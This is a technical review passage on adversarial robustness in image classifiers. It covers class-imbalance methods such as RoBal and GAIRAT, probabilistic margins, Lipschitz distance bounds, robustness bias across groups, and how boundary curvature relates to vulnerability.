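Wu and colleagues designed their own method, RoBal, around these findings. Its final layer is a cosine classifier, which ignores the lengths of the feature and weight vectors and uses only the angle $\theta_i$ between them:

$$z_i=s\cos\theta_i.$$

The constant $s$ is 10 in their experiments. They removed the lengths because the weight vectors of rare classes tend to be shorter, which biases the boundary against those classes, and because successful attacks tended to increase the length of the feature vector more than failed ones did.

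Wu and colleagues found that replacing the ordinary final layer with a cosine classifier reduced the gap between clean and AutoAttack accuracy from 34.2 to 29.4 points. They treat this as evidence that it lowers boundary error. But clean accuracy fell from 62.3% to 56.6% and AutoAttack accuracy from 28.2% to 27.2%, so total robust error rose slightly.

RoBal combines this classifier with the balanced-softmax offset, the extra margin for common classes and the penalty on how far an attack changes the output. With typical settings, for an image from a class of 100 images, the cosine for its own class must be 0.69 higher than the cosine for a class of 5,000 for the two to tie in the loss. For an image from the larger class, the two tie when the cosine for its own class is 0.37 lower. Engineers can leave out the class-size margins and shift the boundary at inference instead.

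The version of RoBal that favours robustness reached 74.5% clean accuracy and 32.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on the main dataset. Its AutoAttack accuracy was 1.5 points higher than with the class bias alone. At imbalance ratios from 10 to 100, RoBal gained 3.0 to 5.6 points over plain adversarial training. On a 100-class dataset with a 10-to-1 imbalance, RoBal and TRADES both reached 18.7% under AutoAttack, but RoBal's clean accuracy was higher, at 50.4% compared with 43.7%.

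RoBal's advantage over balanced softmax, a simpler correction, also depends on the attack. In Yue and colleagues' test, the full method led by 4.0 points under PGD but was only level under AutoAttack. Much of this difference came from the cosine classifier. Adding it to balanced softmax raised PGD accuracy from 31.9% to 34.7% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy by about a point. Yue and colleagues suggest that normalising the vectors shrinks the gradients that PGD uses. A classifier that removes differences in vector length can therefore still make PGD overstate robustness, which is another reason to prefer balanced softmax as a substitute.

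Yue and colleagues also found that RoBal's published code does not follow the paper's learning-rate schedule, which reduces the rate tenfold at epoch 60 and again at epoch 75. The code instead reduces it tenfold at every epoch after the 60th, and faster still after the 75th, until it is about $10^{-26}$ at epoch 80. Training has effectively stopped by then, so the final network avoids the robust overfitting that appeared when they reduced the rate only twice. RoBal's last-epoch results are therefore closer to early-stopped results.

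### Weighting images by their distance from the boundary

A similar problem arose with a method that weights individual images instead of classes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, argue that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every perturbed image, and so should concentrate on images near the decision boundary. Their method, GAIRAT, estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting the PGD steps $\kappa$ needed to change the prediction, up to a maximum of $K$. The weight is proportional to

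$$1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is a setting. If $\lambda=0$ and $K=10$, an image that the network already misclassifies has about 22,000 times the weight of one that survives all ten steps. Training uses equal weights at first, because distances mean little until the network has learned a reasonable boundary.

On the full, balanced CIFAR-10 dataset, GAIRAT raised the best accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.0% to 57.8%, and clean accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method works better against some attacks than others.

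In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the logits by 10 inside the attack without changing the network. GAIRAT's accuracy fell from 53.8% to 43.9%. The same change made PGD weaker against plain adversarial training, and measured accuracy rose from 46.7% to 52.6%. Running PGD for 200 steps hardly reduced GAIRAT's accuracy, so a longer attack would not have revealed that its robustness was overestimated.

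Hitaj and colleagues describe their attack as restoring the gradient. The attack works by enlarging the logits, so GAIRAT's problem looks more like compressed logits, which make the gradient average over directions, than stretched logits, which make it vanish.

### Probabilistic margins

Wang, Liu and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* that counting steps is also a poor way to measure distance, because the count can take only a few values and depends on the path the attack follows. In one example, PGD failed to change the prediction in 50 steps, but a version with momentum and a better choice of step size succeeded after about 15. GAIRAT would treat that image as safe and give it very little weight.

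Their replacement uses the network's probabilities:

$$\text{PM}=p_y-\max_{j\neq y}p_j.$$

This probabilistic margin varies continuously from −1 to 1 and is zero on the boundary. It does not count attack steps, although the version they prefer measures it on the perturbed image. An image's weight is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(\text{PM}-\beta)}},$$

so images with low or negative margins count for more. The constants $\gamma$ and $\beta$ set how sharply the weight falls and where.

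The table gives results on balanced CIFAR-10 with a small residual network, averaged over five runs. The PGD attack had 100 steps.

| Adversarial training | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.9% | 48.9% | 51.6% | 44.9% |
| GAIRAT | 83.2% | 54.8% | 39.9% | 33.4% |
| Plain with probabilistic margins | 84.5% | 55.3% | 48.9% | 44.2% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 52.7% | 52.3% | 48.1% |
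| TRADES with probabilistic margins | 81.8% | 53.7% | 52.9% | 50.6% |

Compared with plain adversarial training, GAIRAT is almost six points more robust under PGD but almost twelve points less robust under both the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack. Weighting by probabilistic margins removes most of that loss. Adversarial training weighted this way beats the unweighted version by more than six points under PGD, but is still slightly less robust under the two stronger attacks.

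Only the combination with TRADES improves on its unweighted counterpart under every attack. Its AutoAttack gain is 2.5 points on this network but 0.5 points on a larger one. The weights in this version vary much less between images. An image with a margin of −0.8 has about twice the weight of one with a margin of 0.2, compared with about 1,000 times the weight in the version based on plain adversarial training. The weights also apply only to the TRADES penalty, so every image counts equally in the loss on clean inputs. Either difference could help explain the better result, but Wang, Liu and colleagues do not test them separately.

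Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) later reported less favourable results for probabilistic margins in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*. On CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training achieved 48.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 39.6% with probabilistic margins and 37.7% for GAIRAT. Both weighted methods were also less accurate than plain training under AutoAttack on SVHN and CIFAR-100.

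Kanai and colleagues traced the weakness to the logit margins on the training images. Plain adversarial training produced two groups, difficult images with margins near zero and easy ones with large margins. Weighting left the difficult images' margins near zero and shrank those of the easy images. Small margins could result from scaling down all the logits, so the researchers also compared each margin with how quickly the logits change as the image changes, a measure that such scaling does not affect. By this measure, most of the methods that favour difficult images left more images potentially open to attack than plain adversarial training did.

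They also give a reason why larger weights do not solve the problem. If training could move an image's logits freely, a weight of $w$ would raise its logit margin by only about $\ln w$ after long training, so a weight of 100 would add about 4.6. The same slow growth with weight makes the effect of class weights fade in networks that fit their data.

Their alternative replaces the loss for difficult images instead of reweighting it. The new loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. In the same simplified setting, it eventually produces twice the logit margin of weighted cross-entropy, whatever the weights. Applying it to the 40% of images with the smallest margins, and ordinary cross-entropy to the rest, raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.0% to 49.4%.

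## Whether distance to the boundary explains vulnerability

The distance from a correctly classified image to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong. An attacker limited to perturbations of size at most $\epsilon$ can therefore succeed only if this distance is no more than $\epsilon$. So distance explains the vulnerability of correctly classified images by definition. Experiments are still needed to show whether researchers can measure the distance in a real network, whether quantities that are easier to compute correlate with it, and whether class weights change it.

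### Upper and lower limits on the distance

Any successful attack gives an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, because the smallest successful perturbation can't be larger than the one the attack found. Finding the exact distance is much harder. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a very common design. No known method solves such problems efficiently in every case.

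Exact distances can still be computed for very small networks. Marro and Lombardi ran an exact solver on about 2,300 test images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST and compared the exact distances with the shortest ones found by seven simple attacks. The attack distances were on average 2.2% too long on CIFAR-10 and 4.1% too long on MNIST, and a straight line predicted the exact distance from the attack distance almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.99). An error this regular has little effect on comparisons between classes or networks.

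This is less certain for the networks in most class-weight experiments. The largest network in the comparison had about 80,000 parameters, and the ordinarily trained networks classified only 48% to 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also left out the 12% to 16% of images on which the solver failed to finish. The error could also differ between two networks if the attack works less well on one of them, as PGD does when logits are rescaled.

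A lower limit requires a proof that no smaller perturbation works. The usual proof relies on the network's Lipschitz constant $L$, which is the most that its outputs can change per unit of change in the input:

$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|_2\le L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

$F(x)$ is the vector of logits. To change the prediction, a perturbation has to lower the top logit, raise another one, or both, until the logit margin $m$ is gone. If the two logits change by $a_1$ and $a_2$, the inequality limits $\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2}$ to $L\|\delta\|_2$, so $|a_1|+|a_2|$ is at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|_2$. The distance to the boundary is therefore at least

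$$\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves this bound and uses it to train networks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for other norms. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the $\sqrt2$ becomes 2, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm replaces $\ell_2$ in the definition of $L$.

### Two networks with the same logit margin

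Suppose two networks both give a photograph of a horse a logit of 6 for horse and 2 for cat. For each network, an attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 4 | 4 |
| Lipschitz constant | 2 | 20 |
| Guaranteed distance | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Smallest perturbation found | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The true distance is between 1.41 and 1.8 for network A and between 0.14 and 0.9 for network B. The photograph is therefore safer with network A, although the logit margins are identical. If the smallest perturbation the attack found for network B had been 1.6, the ranges would overlap and we could not tell which network was safer. Brau and colleagues point out that, in general, a large margin is not evidence of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is known.

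Logit adjustment and class weights affect the bound differently. Logit adjustment after training adds a constant to each logit, which leaves $L$ unchanged. If one class is 100 times as common as the other, the adjustment raises the horse's margin by 4.6, and the guaranteed distance rises from 1.41 to 3.04 for network A but only from 0.14 to 0.30 for network B. Class weights act during training, so they can change both the margin and $L$. A larger margin on horses after reweighting could therefore mean that the boundary is farther away, that the logits have become steeper, or both.

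### How loose the guarantees are

On an ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues could guarantee a median distance of only 0.012, while DeepFool's perturbations had a median size of 0.97, about 80 times larger. Most of this gap came from the estimate of $L$, which they calculated by multiplying together limits for the individual layers. That estimate was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. Even if they had used the steepest slope near each image instead of a single constant, the guaranteed distance would have been smaller than the attack distance by a factor of about 1.8.

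Their training method makes the guarantee much tighter. It adds $\sqrt2\,cL$ to the logit of every wrong class during training, so the network has to keep each image at least $c$ from the boundary to get a low loss. The median guarantee rose to 1.02, and the attack distances were typically only 1.7 times as large as the guarantees. On SVHN, the method raised accuracy against $\ell_2$ perturbations of size 0.5 from 21.0% to 55.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%. LDAM also builds a margin into the loss, but it sets that margin in logits, so the network can partly satisfy it by becoming steeper. Using a larger $c$ for rare classes could apply LDAM's idea to distances.

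Some newer networks are designed to have tight bounds. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks from orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, so multiplying the layers' limits loosens the bound only a little. They scaled this design to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet photographs. Brau and colleagues also describe two-class networks whose score, near the boundary, equals the distance to it, because the score's slope there is exactly 1.

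Standard networks have no such bounds. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, call the global bounds for these networks vacuous and estimate the slope near each image instead. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detector rejected every adversarial example they tested, but they could prove only 62% to 82% of those rejections. A local estimate provides no guarantee if it is too small.

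Most of these guarantees use the $\ell_2$ norm, whereas the class-weight experiments mostly use $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, such an attack can have an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.74, so an $\ell_2$ guarantee needs a radius of at least 1.74 to rule out all of these attacks.

### Whether logit margins rank images correctly

Researchers often replace distance with a measure that is easier to compute, such as Tran and colleagues' gap between the two highest predicted probabilities. With two classes, this gap equals $\tanh(m/2)$, where the margin $m$ is the difference between the two logits. A margin of 4 gives a gap of 0.96 and a margin of 8 gives 0.999, so in a linear model the gap barely changes when the distance doubles. Halving all the logits lowers the gap from 0.96 to 0.76 without moving the boundary.

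The logit margin does not level off in this way, but it still depends on the scale of the logits. Even so, it can be useful within a single network if images with larger margins are also farther from the boundary. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call this property margin consistency. They prove that a margin threshold can separate vulnerable images from robust ones at every attack size if and only if the network has this property.

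They tested 32 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They used the FAB attack to estimate the distance from each of 10,000 test images to the boundary, then compared the ranking of images by distance with the ranking by logit margin. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, $(1+\tau)/2$ is the share of image pairs that both rankings put in the same order.

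In 30 of the networks, $\tau$ was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the margin ordered about 84% to 93% of pairs correctly. The margin was much less reliable in the other two, where $\tau$ was 0.28 and 0.43. A threshold that flagged 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged 12% to 33% of the robust images in the first 30 networks, and about 83% in the other two.

One of the two networks had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, among the highest in the study, so poor robustness does not explain these failures. Both networks came from training methods designed to increase the distance to the boundary directly, which suggests that changing how a network treats distance can break the link between distance and logit margin. Two networks are too few to establish this, but they are a reason to check the link again after reweighting.

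A known Lipschitz constant would not guarantee that margins rank images correctly by distance to the boundary either. Suppose the score of a two-class network can change by at most 3 per unit of distance. An image at distance 1 can then have a margin of 3, while an image at distance 2 has a margin of only 1. Both margins are within the limit, but they wrongly rank the second image as closer to the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues suspect that margins rank images correctly when a network's features roughly preserve distances in the directions that lead to the boundary.

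Ngnawé and colleagues also compared classes in two of the networks. In the one with high margin consistency, logit margins also ranked inputs by distance to the boundary within each class, and classes with shorter distances had smaller logit margins. In the other, which had low consistency, the link between logit margin and distance varied considerably in strength between classes, so comparing logit margins across classes would have been misleading. They did not test networks trained on long-tailed data or with class weights.

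Other evidence for logit margins is less direct. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that, across 84 trained networks, the images whose predictions flip are mostly those with small margins, but this result does not come from a search for the smallest adversarial perturbation. In *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026), a new loss raised the average margin by 58% and the size of the logits by only 5%. Larger logits therefore explain little of the increase in margin, although this comparison does not measure how steeply the logits change around each image.

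### Robustness bias

Groups with similar accuracy can be at different distances from the boundary. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021) say a classifier has robustness bias if one group's members are significantly closer to the boundary, or farther from it, than everyone else. The groups can be classes or can be defined by attributes such as gender.

Their constructed example has two classifiers that classify every point correctly. With the first, an attacker with a fixed budget can flip the predictions for 70% of one subgroup and 30% of the other. The second draws a different boundary through the same data, and the same attacker can flip 30% of each subgroup. The two classifiers have the same accuracy but can be told apart by the points' distances to the boundary.

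To compare groups on real data, Nanda and colleagues plot a curve $I_P(\tau)$ for each group $P$, which gives the share of the group that is correctly classified and farther than $\tau$ from the boundary. At $\tau=0$ this is the group's clean accuracy, and at any larger $\tau$ it is the group's robust accuracy against attacks of that size. The curve therefore shows how accuracy changes with attack size, which accuracy at a single $\epsilon$ does not.

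They then compare the areas under the curves. For a group of images with distances $d$,

$$\int_0^\infty I_P(\tau)\,d\tau=\text{average of } d \text{ over the group, counting mistakes as } 0 .$$

This area combines accuracy with distance. If a classifier gets 90% of cats right at an average distance of 1.0 and 60% of horses right at an average distance of 1.2, the area is 0.90 for cats but only 0.72 for horses, even though the correctly classified horses are farther from the boundary. Nanda and colleagues also define a version that compares only correctly classified members at a chosen $\tau$, which avoids this problem.

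The study tested ordinarily trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two collections of face photographs, UTKFace and Adience, with 151 groups in total based on class, gender or ethnicity. Logistic regression has flat boundaries, so its distances can be calculated exactly. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack each agreed with the exact calculation on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest for 125 groups (83%). Randomised smoothing, which gives a lower limit on the distance for a version of the classifier that averages its answers over noisy copies of the input, agreed for 101 (67%). Guessing would be right about half the time, so these estimates are informative but can easily be wrong about a particular group.

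In deep networks, the two attacks agreed in 94% of 755 comparisons. On UTKFace, where the task was to predict age, people aged 40 to 60 and people labelled as Black tended to be closer to the boundary in every network. Children under 15 and people labelled as Asian tended to be farther away. Whether other age groups were closer or farther depended on the network. Nanda and colleagues conclude that both the data and the learned boundary contribute to robustness bias.

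They also trained networks with a penalty on differences between groups in distance to the boundary, which made the distances more equal. This shows that training can change group distances, but not that class weights do. Equal distances can also result from moving the safer group closer to the boundary.

### Ordinary excess risk and boundary susceptibility

A classifier can fail under attack because it makes avoidable mistakes on clean inputs or because too many inputs lie near its boundary. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) separates these causes for two-class problems. Subtracting the best possible classifier's clean error from a classifier's own clean error gives its ordinary excess risk, $\mathcal E_0$, and subtracting the same benchmark from its robust error gives its adversarial excess risk, $\mathcal E_r$, where $r$ is the size of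 the attack.

Their boundary susceptibility, $B_r$, is the share of all inputs whose predicted class an attack of size $r$ can change. Boundary error counts only inputs that were right to begin with, whereas susceptibility also counts wrong ones. For a given classifier, it therefore depends on where the inputs are but not on their labels. Zhang, Peng and Yang prove that

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathcal E_0+B_r\big)\;\le\;\mathcal E_r\;\le\;\mathcal E_0+B_r .$$

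The earlier example with ten times as many cats as horses shows how this applies to class weights. Both classes have a standard deviation of 1, their means are −1 and +1, and the attack size is 0.2. The best possible clean error on a test set with equal numbers of each class is 15.9%.

| | No weights | Weight of 10 on horses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary excess risk | 12.9 points | 0 |
| Boundary susceptibility | 8.6% | 9.7% |
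| Boundary error | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| Adversarial excess risk | 17.3 points | 5.3 points |

The class weight lowers adversarial excess risk by 12 points, even though it leaves slightly more inputs close to the boundary. The improvement comes entirely from fewer mistakes on clean inputs, not from changes in distance to the boundary.

Zhang, Peng and Yang also show that some susceptibility can be unavoidable. Suppose horses are more likely than cats only in a narrow strip of the input space. A classifier can ignore the strip and misclassify most inputs in it, or follow the strip and leave inputs on both sides within reach of an attack. In the worst case, this error remains even for a classifier that knows the true probabilities everywhere, and it can shrink more slowly than the attack. Under one combination of the theory's settings, the error is proportional to $r^{0.75}$, where $r$ is the size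 of the attack, so an attack one tenth as large still causes more than a sixth of the error.

The theory does not include class weights, but they would change which strips the best classifier follows. With a weight of 100 on horses, the best classifier predicts "horse" wherever the unweighted probability of a horse is above about 1%. This could create new strips or merge existing ones, so the theory does not predict whether susceptibility would rise or fall.

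### What would show that weights change the distance

Average distance to the decision boundary is a poor measure of vulnerability. Suppose nine images are at distance 1 and a tenth is at distance 11. If the tenth moves to distance 1, the average halves from 2 to 1, but an attacker with a limit of 0.5 still can't flip any of them. If instead all ten images start at distance 1, and five move to 0.4 while the other five move to 1.6, the average stays at 1, but the attacker can now flip five. Nanda and colleagues' curves would show both changes correctly.

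Changes in accuracy can also distort a comparison because they change which images are included in the average. In the ten-to-one example, the weight moves the boundary 1.15 farther from every horse the classifier already got right, but the average distance among correctly classified horses rises by only 0.54, from 0.75 to 1.29, because the newly correct horses are all close to the boundary. Comparing the same images before and after reweighting avoids this distortion.

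Even a clear fall in distance after reweighting would not prove that favouring one class caused it. Giving 50 horses a weight of 100 alongside 5,000 cats raises the total weight from 5,050 to 10,000, which is similar to doubling the learning rate. The weights also make training noisier, and they can change the point at which an engineer decides to stop. An experiment could separate these explanations with a few controls:

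- Train weighted and unweighted networks from the same random starting points, repeat this many times, and scale the weights so that they average 1.
- Try a range of weights, including some that favour the common class. If the weights move the boundary, distances should change gradually with the weight and in the opposite direction when it favours cats.
- Give the same large weights to 50 random images instead of the 50 horses. This keeps most of the added noise but removes the advantage for horses.
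- Measure every network with the same group of attacks, at several stages of training, and compare networks with similar clean accuracy as well as similar training time.
- Add a constant to the unweighted network's horse logit until it predicts "horse" as often as the weighted network does. If the distances then match, the weights probably did little more than shift the boundary. If they don't, the weights probably changed the features or the shape of the boundary as well.

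Wu and colleagues ran a test similar to the last of these. They subtracted a class bias from a trained network's logits and got almost the same results as training with the bias. But they tested balanced softmax instead of class weights, and they measured accuracy at one attack size instead of each image's distance to the boundary.

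## Whether the curvature of the boundary adds to the explanation

If we know exactly how far an image is from the decision boundary, we don't need to know the boundary's shape to tell whether the best possible attack will succeed. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) points out that a curved boundary is therefore not necessarily easier to attack than a flat one. Curvature could still help explain why the boundary is close, and it affects how precisely an attacker has to aim.

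Suppose three boundaries in two dimensions each lie at distance 1 from an image. The first is a circle of radius 1 centred on the image. The second is a straight line. The third is a circle of radius 1 whose centre is at distance 2 from the image, and the wrong class fills its inside. The table gives the size of the perturbation that reaches each boundary.

| Direction of the perturbation | Curved around the image | Flat | Curved away from the image |
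|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the nearest point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20° off | 1 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| 60° off | 1 | 2 | Never reaches it |

An attacker who finds the best direction needs a perturbation of size 1 in every case, but random noise or a poor attack would succeed most often against the circle.

### Curvature of the boundary and of the loss

Let $F(x)$ be the logit of a wrong class minus the logit of the correct one, so that the boundary between the two classes is where $F(x)=0$. At a point $z$ on the boundary, the curvature in a direction $v$ along the surface is

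$$\kappa(z,v)=\frac{v^\top H_F\,v}{\|v\|_2^2\;\|\nabla F(z)\|_2},$$

where $H_F$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $F$. A circle of radius 2 has a curvature of 1/2 and a flat boundary has a curvature of 0. With this choice of $F$, positive curvature means that the boundary bends towards the image and negative curvature means that it bends away. For CIFAR-10 images, with their 3,072 colour values, the boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the surface.

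Many papers instead measure the curvature of the loss, using its Hessian with respect to the image. This curvature can be large even where the boundary is flat. The earlier linear classifier with $w=(3,4)$ has a flat boundary, but the largest curvature of its loss at the boundary is 6.25. Multiplying its logits by ten raises this to 625 without moving or bending the boundary. The value of $\kappa$ stays the same because its numerator and denominator grow by the same factor.

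### The quadratic argument

The best-known argument that curvature makes networks vulnerable concerns the loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, consider a two-class model and approximate its loss near an image $x$ by a quadratic:

$$\ell(x+r)\approx \ell(x)+g^\top r+\tfrac12\,r^\top H r.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $H$ is its Hessian. The model's answer is right as long as the loss is below a threshold. For cross-entropy the threshold is $\ln 2$, because a loss below $\ln 2$ means the correct class has a probability above one half. Let $c$ be the gap between the loss at $x$ and this threshold, let $\nu$ be the largest curvature of the loss, and let $u$ be the direction in which it occurs.

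A perturbation of length $\alpha$ can raise the approximate loss by at most $\|g\|\alpha+\tfrac12\nu\alpha^2$. Setting this equal to $c$ and solving for $\alpha$ gives a lower limit on the smallest successful perturbation $r^*$. An attacker can also simply move along $u$, where the slope is $|g^\top u|$, which gives an upper limit. Both limits use the same formula for the step needed at a slope of $s$:

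$$\alpha(s)=\frac{\sqrt{s^2+2\nu c}-s}{\nu},\qquad \alpha(\|g\|)\;\le\;\|r^*\|\;\le\;\alpha(|g^\top u|).$$

The limits are equal if the gradient points in the most curved direction. Suppose it does, and that $c$ and $\|g\|$ are both 1. With no curvature, the attacker needs a step of length 1. With a curvature of 4, a step of 0.5 is enough, because the slope contributes 0.5 to the loss and the curvature contributes $\tfrac12\times4\times0.5^2=0.5$. A curvature of 12 reduces the step to $1/3$. Doubling the slope with no curvature would also reduce the step from 1 to 0.5, so a short distance alone doesn't show whether slope or curvature is responsible.

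On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the alignment between the gradient and the most curved direction as the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine averaged 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. In the example with a curvature of 4, the smallest perturbation would be between 0.50 and 0.61 if the alignment were 0.43.

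The formula also shows why comparing raw loss curvature between weighted and unweighted classes would be misleading. For the same network, including a class weight of 100 in the loss multiplies $c$, $g$ and the curvature $\nu$ by 100 but does not change the limits on the perturbation.

The main weakness of the argument is the quadratic approximation, which can be poor for images that the model classifies confidently. The horse at $(2,1)$ in the earlier linear example is at distance 1 from the boundary, but the formula gives 2.7 because the loss is almost flat at that point, with a slope of 0.033 and a curvature of 0.17. The limits therefore help explain how curvature could matter, but they do not guarantee that an image is safe.

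### Curvature regularisation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the idea by training ordinary ResNet-18 networks further on DeepFool's adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. Before and after, they estimated all 3,072 curvatures of the loss at each of 100 test images by comparing gradients at nearby points. At first, a few curvatures were large and most were close to zero. The large ones fell sharply after the extra training. Two-dimensional slices also showed a boundary that was flatter and farther from the image, but the researchers measured the curvature of the loss, not of the boundary.

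A flatter loss also makes single-step attacks more effective relative to multi-step ones, because the gradient at the image is a better guide to the loss in the rest of the epsilon-ball. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the original CIFAR-10 network had 38.0% accuracy under the single-step fast gradient sign method and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After adversarial training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

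Adversarial training could lower curvature as a side effect of something else that makes the network robust. To check this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed a penalty called CURE (curvature regularisation), which they added to the loss on clean images:

$$L_r=\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|^2.$$

The direction $z$ comes from the signs of the gradient, since curvature tends to be high in these directions. The step length is set by $h$. The penalty is large if the gradient changes quickly along $z$. Training with this penalty for 20 epochs gave the following accuracies on CIFAR-10, where the attack was 20-step PGD at 8/255.

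| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide network, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide network, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On SVHN, with a limit of 12/255, CURE raised accuracy under PGD from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with 33% for adversarial training. A gradient-free attack was no more effective than PGD against the wide CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack reduced the CURE networks' accuracy to 33.7% and 38.5%, about three points below the PGD figures, so most of the gain is real. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature is a cause of adversarial training's robustness, not merely a by-product.

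### Separating curvature from slope

That conclusion is too strong, because CURE changes more than curvature. A network can also reduce the penalty by making its loss less steep everywhere, which shrinks the difference between any two gradients.

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, measured slope and curvature separately. They divided the largest curvature of the loss by its slope, so that scaling the loss would not affect the result. Their method lowers this normalised curvature by using a smoother activation function and limiting how steep each layer can be. They compared it with a direct penalty on the slope, CURE and adversarial training, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Every network in the table had a clean accuracy between 76.5% and 77.4%. The attacks were $\ell_2$ PGD with the sizes shown.

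| Training | Slope | Normalised curvature | Accuracy, size 0.1 | Accuracy, size 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Slope penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Low curvature and slope penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Cutting curvature by about three quarters without lowering the slope added only two points of accuracy. Another low-curvature method in the study, which combined a smooth activation with a penalty on the network's parameters, gave a similar result, with a curvature of 70, a slope of 18 and 38.0% accuracy at size 0.1. CURE more than halved both slope and curvature. It was as robust as the network with the slope penalty, which had the same slope and lower curvature, so most of CURE's benefit in this test probably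 came from reducing the slope.

Curvature seems to make some difference once the slope is small. Adding the low-curvature method to the slope penalty raised accuracy by 2.3 points at perturbation size 0.1 and by 4.6 points at size 0.2, even though the slope rose slightly. This fits the quadratic argument, in which curvature's contribution grows with the square of the perturbation size. It also fits a warning from Srinivas and colleagues that a small slope at the image is not enough if the loss becomes steep a short distance away.

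The size of the effect is harder to reconcile with their theory. It limits the change in the loss to roughly

$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|\,(1+\epsilon\,C),$$

where $C$ is the normalised curvature. Putting the table's averages into this formula with $\epsilon=0.1$ gives a limit for the low-curvature network that is less than a third of the ordinary network's, yet their accuracies were almost the same. One possible reason is that $C$ measures only the most curved direction, which may not be the direction the attack follows. These attacks were also much smaller than the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, so curvature could matter more in the experiments on class weights.

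Results on ImageNet also point to slope as the explanation. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Wang, 2024) reports that a penalty on the slope alone gave 52% robust accuracy, compared with 56% for the best adversarial training with three-step PGD. The penalty worked well only in networks with smooth activation functions. A smooth network's slope changes gradually, so reducing it at the image also reduces it nearby. Low curvature may therefore do more to help other methods work than to make a network robust by itself.

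### Measurements of the boundary itself

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the curvature of the boundary. For two small CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training, they found the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 validation images and calculated the principal curvatures there. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few.

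The curvature was also asymmetric, with more strongly negative than positive values, so on average the boundary near natural images bent away from them. Near images that already had a small adversarial perturbation, it tended to bend the other way. The average curvature had one sign for 97% of natural images in one network and 94% in the other, and the opposite sign for 96% and 93% of perturbed images. (The table of these results prints the signs the other way round from the text, but the paper's method for detecting attacks uses the signs given here.)

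The asymmetry is closer to the case in the last column of the opening table, where a perturbation has to point in roughly the right direction. It does not support the idea that networks are vulnerable because the boundary wraps tightly around each image.

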